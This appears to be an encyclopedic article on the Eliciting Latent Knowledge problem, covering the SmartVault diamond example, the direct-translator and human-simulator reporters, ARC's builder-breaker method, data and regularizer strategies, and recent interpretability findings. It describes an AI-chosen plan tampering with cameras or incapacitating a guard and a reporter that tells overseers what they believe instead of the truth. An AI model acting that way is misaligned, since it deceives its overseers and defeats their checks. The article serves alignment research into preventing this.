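# Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem, the attempts to solve it, and how researchers have judged the results

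## The problem: a model that knows the diamond is gone

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine learning model to report what it has worked out about the world, when people cannot check some of those facts and an answer that merely looks right to them would earn the same reward. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded earlier that year, set out the problem in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named it, illustrated it with a running example about a diamond in a vault, and described a long series of attempted solutions, none of which they thought good enough. They hoped to make significant progress or get a clear sense of the difficulty by the end of 2022.

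"Latent" knowledge is information that a model builds up because it helps with some other task. Christiano's example, in a seminar announcement that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame. The model has no output that states the velocities.

Language models give a more familiar example. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts by considering how language models answer when asked what happens if you break a mirror. A weak model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. If you then asked the advanced model whether that is true, it would probably call it a superstition, though Alexander says he hasn't tried this.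 That suggests the model has the correct information but gives the other answer because its training rewarded likely continuations of text, and text about broken mirrors tends to continue with bad luck.

Researchers worried about this problem before it was called eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had for years discussed "ontology identification", the problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to ours. The earliest write-up they know of is a 2011 paper on "ontological crises", about what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described essentially the same failure as the vault story in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", and John Wentworth had asked what a model's hidden variables correspond to in the world, which he called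 "the pointers problem". In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues claim as their own a more precise statement of the problem, a set of possible approaches, and an account of why it seems hard. They also narrowed the problem to models trained by gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error) and to questions with plain answers.

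### The SmartVault

Imagine a building, the SmartVault, that holds a single diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, which can combine in complicated ways to stop even a very clever thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but has no idea how to operate all that machinery, so she has an AI system do it. The system in Christiano and colleagues has these parts:

1. A *predictor* takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out.
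2. People watch forecast footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search runs through many candidate action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose forecast footage earns the best judgement. (A realistic system would search more cleverly than by brute force, but the argument doesn't depend on how.)

This approach is attractive because the owner can judge a plan by its result without understanding the actions, which may involve four hundred actuators in an order that makes no sense to her.

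The trouble is that the search relies on people's approval of the forecast footage. Some action sequences keep the thief out, but others let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecast footage for these looks perfect too, so people approve of it. In the Astral Codex Ten version, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system could be clever enough to stop the thief easily, but it selects for approval, and helping with the photograph is one way to get it. Alexander therefore warns against reading the example as a thief outwitting an AI.

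The owner could buy more cameras, point cameras at the cameras, or send a guard in to look. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because whether it works depends on how good the system's plans are compared with the sensors, and nobody can guarantee that in advance. The guard is in effect one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. They also dislike the arrangement because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system is in an arms race with it. She could instead refuse to use any system that picks plans she can't follow. But if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

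So they try to get the information out of the predictor instead. The argument that the predictor knows the diamond is gone rests on its accuracy. Once somebody has tampered with the camera, the footage depends on what that person did to the camera and no longer on what happens in the room. A predictor that took the camera to be working normally would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. If the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on screen, its computation must somehow account for the tampering. Whether the camera is showing the room is a question anyone can understand, and it concerns physical objects, so people don't need to settle what the AI is "trying" to do. If they could get an honest answer to it, they could reject every plan that involves tampering without learning how the tampering works.

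### A reporter, trained on easy questions

The predictor outputs only video, so engineers need to add a part that answers questions. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then rendering it as video. (A real network may not divide this neatly.) Engineers can attach another output, or "head", that branches off after the first stage and produces answers in words. This head is the *reporter*. It has access to everything the predictor has inferred, and the problem is how to train it to include that information in its answers.

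The obvious approach is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, using plans so simple that a person can see everything that happened by examining the video and the actions. Sometimes it tries to tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that nobody could miss it. People answer questions about these clips, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The owner then uses the reporter on complicated plans, where people have no reliable answers to train it with, and hopes that it will still answer honestly.

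This is the baseline strategy. The predictor already understands the scene, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer might be to put that understanding into words. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this as plausible at first sight, then tries to describe a case where it goes wrong.

### Two reporters and two Bayes nets

For that they need a definite model of the predictor's internals, and they use a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities connected by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. It also includes the probabilities that describe each dependence. A small net for the vault might have four nodes: whether a thief got in, whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether a photograph covers the lens, and what the camera shows. Arrows run from the thief to the diamond and the photograph, and from those two to the camera image. Once you fix the nodes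 you have observed, you can calculate probabilities for the rest, which is what "inference" means here. If the camera shows a diamond, a diamond on the pedestal becomes more likely, and so does a photograph over the lens.

In Christiano and colleagues' test case, the predictor contains an enormous net of this kind, with nodes for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, it fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. People also have a net, but it differs from the predictor's. When a labeller answers a question about a clip, she infers the remaining nodes of her own net from the footage and the actions, then uses the ones relevant to the question.

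Two quite different reporters could now give the right answers in training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes, once the predictor has inferred them, into the nodes of the human net. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, which can be "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The conversion is easy to describe. It searches the points for the diamond, then picks the human net's value that fits that place. The reporter answers from the converted nodes, so if the predictor's nodes place the diamond in a robber's pack, the reporter answers "in a robber's pack", whatever the footage looks like.

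The *human simulator* ignores nearly all of that. It takes from the predictor only what a labeller would see: the footage so far, the actions, and the forecast of the later footage. It then reasons from these as the labeller would and gives her answer, which is wrong if she would be fooled.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that nobody has a general recipe for the conversion that the direct translator performs, and it can't show that a suitable conversion always exists. Its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. To find counterexamples, though, it is enough to pick cases where the right conversion is obvious.

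One such case is fully worked out. It takes place in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor has learned the rules and holds a probability for every possible history of the grid. The people of this world never see cells. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the way these counts change they infer objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. Somebody asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Write $P(w)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to grid history $w$ in the light of the observations. The direct translator answers

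$$\sum_w P(w)\,\big[\text{the object's cell pattern is at that place and time in } w\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator answers

$$\sum_w P(w)\sum_h Q\big(h \mid \text{counts}(w)\big)\,\big[\text{the object is at that place and time in } h\big],$$

where $Q(h \mid \text{counts}(w))$ is the probability that a person who saw those counts would give to the history of objects $h$. Look at where $w$ appears inside the inner sum of the second formula: only in $\text{counts}(w)$. Anything the predictor has worked out about the cells that leaves no trace in the counts drops out of the human simulator's answer, and that is the very information people wanted from it.

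The two terms are also used outside the vault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, uses them to describe a model whose internal features track the truth while its outputs suit what an evaluator can currently observe.

### Why the training score can't tell them apart

In a made-up example, the owner trains the reporter on 1,000 easy clips. The diamond stays put in 900 of them, and in the other 100 a thief plainly walks off with it or botches an attempt to cover the camera. People label every clip correctly. The strong AI then runs the vault, and ten of its plans are thefts that no person could detect from the footage and the actions.

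| Reporter | Correct answers on 1,000 easy clips | Correct answers on 10 undetectable thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 10 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 0 |

Training uses only the middle column. The owner cares about the right-hand column, but she can't add those clips to the training set because she would label all ten "the diamond is safe".

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let $H(x)$ be the label a person gives to clip $x$, let $T(x)$ be the answer that the predictor's understanding supports, and let the loss of a reporter be the share of training clips on which its answer differs from the label. An ideal human simulator computes $H(x)$, so its loss is zero on every dataset that people could label. The direct translator computes $T(x)$, so its loss is the share of clips on which $H(x) \neq T(x)$. That share is zero if the labellers make no mistakes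 and positive if they do, so the direct translator can at best match the human simulator's loss.

A single labelling mistake is enough to make the direct translator score lower than the human simulator. Suppose that one of the 1,000 clips shows a fake on the pedestal and the labeller misses it. The direct translator reports the theft and scores 999, while the human simulator copies the mistake and scores 1,000. Astral Codex Ten explains in everyday terms that once the list of approved answers includes a wrong one, "tell the truth" no longer fits the list, but "say what the questioner believes" still does.

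Yudkowsky had treated such errors as central. Christiano and colleagues set them aside, partly because they see several ways of dealing with them. Trainers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative. They could train a critic to point out possible mistakes to the labeller, who would withhold judgement when in doubt. They could also find the few clips that have an outsized influence on the reporter, and discard or recheck them. If 10,000 clips are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. If training takes a billion clips, labellers can make only about one error in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable with enough care and paranoia. One can doubt that, but their main reason for setting errors aside is that even perfect labels would only restore the tie.

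Nothing so far shows that gradient descent would settle on the human simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves open which of the two reporters gradient descent would find, but treats the possibility as enough reason to worry. The search over plans explains why a failure on rare clips would matter so much. Ten bad clips beside a thousand good ones would be a small problem if the vault drew its plans at random, but it picks the plans that score best. With a human simulator as reporter, an undetectable theft produces convincing footage and a reassuring "yes, the diamond is on the pedestal", so it scores as well as real protection does. If the theft is also easier to carry out, the search will tend to choose it, and the reporter won't alert the owner to a theft she can't detect herself.

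### The builder and the breaker

The argument just given is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, here the baseline. A *breaker* describes a test case, here a predictor and a labeller with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case (the direct translator), and the breaker names a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead (the human simulator). The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that the strategy would produce the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

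Both sides may be vague as long as they could be precise if asked, like a mathematician who writes an informal proof believing she could formalize it. Christiano and colleagues also exclude silly counterexamples. A reporter that is honest except in 2022, when it answers "banana" to everything, would also fit the training data, but they expect the ordinary techniques that keep a network from learning needlessly odd rules to prevent this. They want the game to end either with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, and so is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes them doubt that ELK is possible.

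To win a round the breaker has to show that the model gave a plainly bad answer despite knowing better. That takes three things:

1. The model understands the question. It is sufficient, for instance, that it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete, and the case is a central one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has robbed the vault. If somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, it is less clear what to say, and the breaker can't use the case.
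3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition of "knows". It describes signs that a model knows a fact, such as a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and lowers its loss. Beyond these signs, the final decision rests on human judgement, and the report describes a proper definition as unlikely before somebody solves the problem. This would be a serious weakness if the known failures were borderline, but they aren't. If a predictor forecasts a diamond on screen *because* a fake is going onto the pedestal, there is little doubt that it knows about the fake.

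A solution to ELK must make a model answer honestly without adding much computation. The starting point is the "unaligned benchmark", a model $M$ that developers would train anyway, without regard to honesty. A solution supplies a modified model $M^+$ that also answers questions in natural language. Training $M^+$ should take about as much computation as training $M$, and running it should take about as long. When nobody asks it a question, $M^+$ should do about as well as $M$ at the original task. When somebody does, it should never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation $M$ needs. These limits follow from the earlier point about incentives, since people will keep buying vaults without honest models if vaults with them cost ten times as much.

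### Only plain questions

ELK restricted to unambiguous cases is called "narrow" ELK. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. The model doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and it may leave out events they have no concepts for.

Some of their examples help to place the boundary. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no concept of "the same chair". If asked whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago, it should still say yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If somebody has replaced the chair with an identical one, an answer that hides this is wrong. In another example, Bob says that Paris is the capital of France. If a tiny machine in his head worked out the answer and moved his neurons accordingly,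 it would be false to say that he answered from what he learned in school. But if Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7 only because of such a machine, "it was random" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no finer account of why anybody says 7.

In each case the model has to distinguish the ordinary history behind what people observe from one that somebody arranged to look the same. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this ability is enough to make a powerful AI safe, though that isn't obvious, since people also care about matters far less clear than chairs and diamonds. They argue that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. They add that whether people are alive and well is seldom unclear unless something has already gone wrong.

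Narrow ELK can miss some kinds of manipulation, a gap that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses at length. In its example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing happened along the way that she would have recognized as manipulation, so narrow ELK gives no warning. The paper tentatively proposes comparing the many futures that looked equally good to her beforehand and noticing that she ends up loving paperclips in hardly any of them. It presents this as a best guess with many complications still to sort out, but plausible enough that researchers needn't reject a solution to ELK merely because it can't detect this kind of manipulation.

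### Why the worst case, and why Bayes nets

One plausible failure is enough to rule out a strategy in this game, however well it might do in practice. Most engineering doesn't work this way, and Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for using such a strict standard. They fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. Any method that depends on people seeing through the system's plans has this weakness. They also suspect that it may be easier to make progress on the worst case. A researcher can test dozens of strategies against a simple imaginary predictor in the time it would take to test one by experiment, and today's models may be too weak to show the problem.

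The researchers add that people who are relaxed about the problem are usually making a bet. Some expect ELK to prove easy, perhaps because the baseline strategy simply works. Others expect weaker systems, which people can still supervise, to help solve alignment before anyone needs to trust the stronger ones. Either group may be right, but the researchers would prefer not to rely on that. They think that knowing exactly where the baseline could break is useful even to people who make these bets, because they then know what to measure.

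The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that this method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. The game would reject a strategy that fails on an imaginary predictor, even if it would work on every predictor that anybody ever trains.

The most natural objection to everything above is that neural networks don't contain tidy Bayes nets. A real predictor will be a mix of shortcuts, correlations, bits of deduction and things nobody has a name for, so it's unclear why a failure in the tidy case should tell us anything.

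Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor is likely to be messier than a Bayes net. But a worst-case solution has to work for any predictor that is logically consistent and physically possible, and one that reasons with a Bayes net is both, so the builder can't dismiss the case as unlikely. They also argue that a messy predictor will probably do something similar to inference in a Bayes net some of the time, so a solution has to handle this difficulty as well as any others. They tried other simple pictures of how the predictor works, such as one that makes deductions in formal logic, and found much the same counterexamples. They add that it would be odd if a reporter that was honest about a messy predictor had to lie about a tidy one, since it is easy to say what honesty would look like in the tidy case. Readers made the same complaint about the assumption that *people* reason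 with Bayes nets, and ARC's researchers gave the same answer.

This seems like a good reason to reject the baseline as a worst-case solution, but it is much less help in predicting how often, and at what scale, real networks would turn into human simulators. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" allows that messiness could change the scale. In what it calls a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might not fail on a messy network until that network had a trillion, since most of its parameters wouldn't belong to any single model of the world. The report also predicts that going from simple cases to messy ones would eventually take experiments. Since the baseline fails in the worst case, the builder's most obvious next move is to look for training data on which the two reporters would give different answers.

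## Attempt 1: better training data

Under the baseline strategy, the human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well, because every label records what a person concluded from the footage and the actions, and the human simulator reproduces those conclusions. If a better-informed source labeled some clips that would fool an onlooker, the direct translator would get those clips right and the human simulator would get them wrong. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of building such a dataset. The breaker defeats the first two with bad reporters that are better informed than the original human simulator, and the third with a model of the world that may leave people unable to label the clips.

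### An operator who tries to fool an observer

A trusted person works the vault's actuators by hand and tries to deceive people who are watching. The operator then answers the questions about the clip, instead of an observer. She knows what she did, so her labels are right even when the footage misleads everyone else.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities, any of which a person might think of if she looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around 9. An observer who suspects tampering thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any was used, and decides the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer makes the same mistake. If an observer's three ideas were drawn at random from the hundred, this reporter would miss the tampering in 97% of such clips, so training would strongly penalize it. The direct translator gets a clip wrong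 only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor.

This rules out the original human simulator. But the operator's trick consists of ideas that a person can have, and the observer could understand it if the operator explained it. So the breaker proposes a reporter that reasons in human concepts more thoroughly than any human does. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. The reporter does the best it can, but it can't do this perfectly for everything a person might think of. For example, an operator could encrypt a message, and an identical person would need exponentially long to recover it from the result.

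Its best is good enough, for the following reason. The operator has tampered with the camera so that the footage looks normal. If the predictor forecast that footage correctly, it must have spotted the vulnerability, and then a reporter of similar ability working in human concepts can spot it as well. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator doesn't know about it either and gives the same wrong answer. Either way the clip doesn't favour the direct translator. (Christiano and colleagues admit that this skips some subtleties about computation.)

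The two reporters can give different answers once the strong AI runs the vault. The AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the tampering, while the other reporter has no concept of the physics involved and answers that all is well. It does so even though it learned to give the answers of operators, who would be expected to know about an attack they carried out. An operator limited to human concepts could only have carried out this attack by accident, and she would be as surprised as the observer. Christiano and colleagues concede that an accident isn't the most likely explanation, but they still think a network could plausibly generalize this way, because its training included nothing so improbable.

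### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If people don't understand the physics, the obvious fix is to teach them. People extend their concepts by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI systems might speed this up enough for human understanding to keep up with the predictor's. An operator who has learned about the transistors can stage the attack herself and label the clips correctly, and a reporter that reasons only in the old human concepts will then get those clips wrong.

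The assistants might mislead people, so researchers have proposed ways of training trustworthy ones. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person judges between them, on the theory that a flaw is easier to see when an opponent points it out. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI, each of which handles a piece of it. Developers then train a new AI to match the team's answers, and the cycle repeats. Either method might fail, but the builder is allowed to assume that both work, and that the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as they can. Christiano had looked for obstacles to these methods, and he considered the most severe to be those that remain even under this assumption.

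The breaker replies that the assistants may need too much computation. Gradient descent makes whatever changes to a network improve its predictions, whereas scientists make changes that they understand. There is no particular reason why both should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, so the assistants could reach that limit before they have taught people everything the predictor knows.

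The bad reporter now reasons as well as it can in the richest set of concepts that people could reach within that budget. It can't simulate a person together with her assistants, because each assistant is about as capable as the AI and simulating several would take more computation than it has. This makes answering harder, but its answers only have to be right on the clips that people and assistants manage to label, and they are right as far as those people and assistants can tell.

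This counterexample seems weaker than the one against the operator. Nobody has shown that gradient descent has such an advantage, and Christiano and colleagues allow that a builder might still argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong (IDA is iterated amplification), also objects that the owner of a diamond isn't competing with anybody. She loses nothing if her neighbour protects his diamond more cheaply, so she can pay for as much computation as an honest reporter needs. She could even have AI systems debate the vault's plans, instead of using debate only to train the reporter.

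That is fair to the diamond story, but less so to the problem behind it, since Christiano and colleagues limited the computation because they expect developers to choose systems that need less of it over honest ones. The post accepts that the amount of computation needed could be crucial in a race between AI laboratories. But it is right that the counterexample gives no reason to think debate or amplification would produce false answers if somebody used all the computation they require, though nobody knows how much that is.

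### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is such a cheap way to learn about the world, perhaps people could use it to revise their own beliefs. That is the idea of *imitative generalization*, which Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains with photographs of dogs. In the training photographs every husky stands on snow, and in the new ones some stand on grass. A network may learn that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in its lower half, a rule that fits the training photographs perfectly. A person would find that rule absurd, and the method makes use of her judgement:

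1. One model learns to imitate how plausible a person finds a set of instructions $z$, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Another learns to imitate how likely a person who accepts $z$ would consider the label $y$ for a photograph $x$.
3. A search looks for the instructions that score best on both counts.
4. People use the winning instructions to label new photographs, and a final model learns from their labels.

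If $D$ is the set of labelled training photographs and $P_H$ stands for a person's probabilities, the search maximizes

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z).$$

By Bayes' rule this is, up to a constant, the log of the probability the person should give to $z$ after seeing all of $D$. The snow rule and the fluffy-dog rule do equally well on the sum, but the fluffy-dog rule has a larger first term, so it scores higher overall.

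For the vault, $z$ is a change to the human Bayes net, and the search looks for the change that lets people (with AI assistance) best predict what the camera will show next. The search may use as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would take. People then adopt the new beliefs, use them to operate the vault, and label the clips. If all goes well, their beliefs are the best that gradient descent could find with that much computation, and a reporter that relies only on what people could have learned through science gets some of the clips wrong.

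It's hard to say what form $z$ should take. A text containing everything a vision model knows would be enormous, and words may be a poor way to convey how proteins fold. Barnes suggests a neural network with notes attached, such as "dog ears" on one neuron. Someone then has to check that the notes are true. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits the training photographs as well as a correct note does. Barnes hopes that people would reject it when they saw the supposed husky signal fire without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. Because these questions are unsettled, the method is more a research proposal than an algorithm.

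Christiano and colleagues again make optimistic assumptions, and the strategy still fails. They want the search to add the transistor physics and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. Someone who adopted this net could predict the footage very well and have no idea how to say whether the diamond is in the room.

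The first term of the formula does not prevent this. It counts against such a net, which people would find implausible, but it counts only once, while the sum grows with every clip. If people consider a familiar model a thousand times more plausible than an alien one, the familiar model starts with an advantage of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If the alien model does better by only 0.01 per clip, it catches up after about 690 clips, and a predictor would train on far more than that.

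### Ontology mismatch

In this field, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human ones. Christiano and colleagues reserve the older term *ontology identification* for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model and the main difficulty is finding how that model corresponds to the human one.

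In the textbook example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI's model uses atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI's model uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but not very likely, and if it did happen, they would expect the translation between the two to be relatively easy to pick out. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than people's. For example, an AI might predict the long-term future from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants.

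They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's way of thinking is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not recognize its parts as concepts. The AI might reason directly from a tangle of correlations, or mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think. They consider it plausible that AI systems will think in largely familiar concepts, but they don't believe anybody knows enough to count on it.

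Even a complete solution to ontology identification might leave most of ELK unsolved. A predictor could train a smaller model inside itself to handle part of its task, and that inner model could have latent knowledge of its own. Christiano and colleagues had a rough hope of applying ELK again to such inner models, but were "very uncertain" whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

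### Evidence from language models

Whether language models share our concepts is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They grouped 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments by each model's vectors for them, then compared the groups with 34 human categories such as furniture and birds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. The models matched people much less well on how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, for example, but the correlation between such ratings and the vectors at the input layer was below 0.2 for most models.

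At least for single words, the model's categories match human ones in their broad boundaries but mostly not in their finer structure. This is some evidence of mismatch, though a model whose word vectors don't reflect typicality could still compute it later. The test also began with human categories, so it couldn't have found a concept that people lack.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that most research on the insides of language models has this blind spot, because researchers look for properties they already have words for, such as truth or refusal. They also argue mathematically that most possible distinctions between internal states have no description, because there are only countably many finite descriptions, but an infinite set of states has uncountably many subsets. This is weak evidence about trained models, since nearly all of those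 subsets are arbitrary, and they leave open whether models use any distinctions that people can't express. They propose looking for internal structures that researchers can locate reliably and that change the model's behaviour when altered, but for which no description holds up.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed a tool that finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary (a word or part of one), the internal direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. When they suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. The tool also detected concepts that the model represented internally but did not write. For example, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during safety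 tests. If a predictor reasoned about a theft in this form, a reporter could read something fairly close to human language.

But most of the model's features were outside this set, and the tool mainly finds concepts that have a one-token name. A familiar word also may not have its usual meaning, as the problem of renamed nodes shows.

Studies of what models write, rather than their internals, disagree about how closely models match people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract concepts. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97 between people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models rated words more like people do, though unevenly across ten dimensions of meaning. Neither result helps much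 with ELK, because a model could answer exactly as a human would by simulating one.

### Studying the finished model

In the worst case, the best predictor uses concepts that science couldn't have reached within the budget. Christiano and colleagues argue that ELK could still be solvable, because people would already have the predictor's net and would only have to understand it, not discover it. For comparison, if the aliens who simulate our universe gave us their code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the result into video of ourselves walking around, we might find the parts that correspond to everyday objects in a few years. Working out the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years. The right correspondence might also be obvious once we saw it. If people can recognize the right correspondence, perhaps developers can turn whatever they recognize it by into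 a training objective for the reporter.

People have managed something like this in chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn a concept even if it is alien to them. However, misunderstandings are easier to detect in chess, because a player who has misunderstood an idea will choose worse moves. The footage doesn't reveal whether someone has misread the predictor's nodes, because it looks equally reassuring either way.

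Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any predictor the breaker might propose, rather than hope that people would know it when they saw it. The procedure can take too long for anyone to carry out, but without a description of it they are back at the baseline, and training may well return a reporter that simulates the people and assistants who labelled the clips. They conclude that the training data needs to be combined with a regularizer, a penalty that is larger for the human simulator than for the other reporter.

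## Attempt 2: penalties that favour honest reporters

Training a reporter means adjusting it until some number is as small as possible. In the attempts so far, that number was the reporter's error on labelled clips. A regularizer adds a second term:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on labelled clips} + \lambda \times R(\text{reporter})$$

Here $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. With perfect labels, the first term is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator, so whichever has the smaller penalty has the smaller total loss, even if $\lambda$ is tiny.

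A penalty can also make up for a few labelling mistakes. If people mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of the clips, the human simulator gains $\varepsilon$ on the first term. The direct translator still scores better overall if its penalty is lower by more than $\varepsilon/\lambda$. With one mistake in a thousand clips and $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference in penalties has to exceed 0.01. This is another reason to put off the question of mistakes, since we can't tell how many are tolerable until we know how large a difference a good penalty produces.

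The penalty has to depend on the reporter's internal workings, because its answers in training don't reveal whether it is honest. Below, "human simulator" means the well-informed version, which has the best concepts that people and their AI assistants could reach within the computing budget.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of the world as people understand it, including how its concepts relate to one another. The direct translator only needs to specify where to find each human concept in the predictor. That seems simpler, so the builder proposes penalizing complexity. Machine learning already has tools with roughly this effect, such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and early stopping, which ends training before a network can learn anything elaborate.

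Trainers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The direct translator for that question needs only a few definitions, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model to answer any question well. Even one honest answer would be useful, because trainers could then require a more general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. That doesn't lengthen the human simulator, but it can lengthen the direct translator, which has to pick human concepts out of a larger and stranger net. To see how this plays out, suppose that the human simulator takes 10 million bits to write down, and that the direct translator takes 1 million bits plus 3 more for every node in the predictor's net. (All of these numbers are invented.) The two are equally long when

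$$1{,}000{,}000 + 3n = 10{,}000{,}000,$$

which gives $n = 3$ million nodes.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which one the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 million bits | 10 million bits | Direct translator |
| 3 million | 10 million bits | 10 million bits | Neither |
| 30 million | 91 million bits | 10 million bits | Human simulator |

Asking only one question moves the crossing point but doesn't remove it. If the direct translator for that question takes 10,000 bits plus 0.03 bits per node, it stays shorter until the predictor has 333 million nodes.

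To show why translation might get longer, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to count the people in a room. The function that finds a person in the predictor's model gets more complex as its physics moves further from ours, from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields. The researchers admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that the growth couldn't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. The human simulator can get longer too, because a larger computing budget also allows better AI assistants, which teach people more. But the two lengths need not grow at the same pace.

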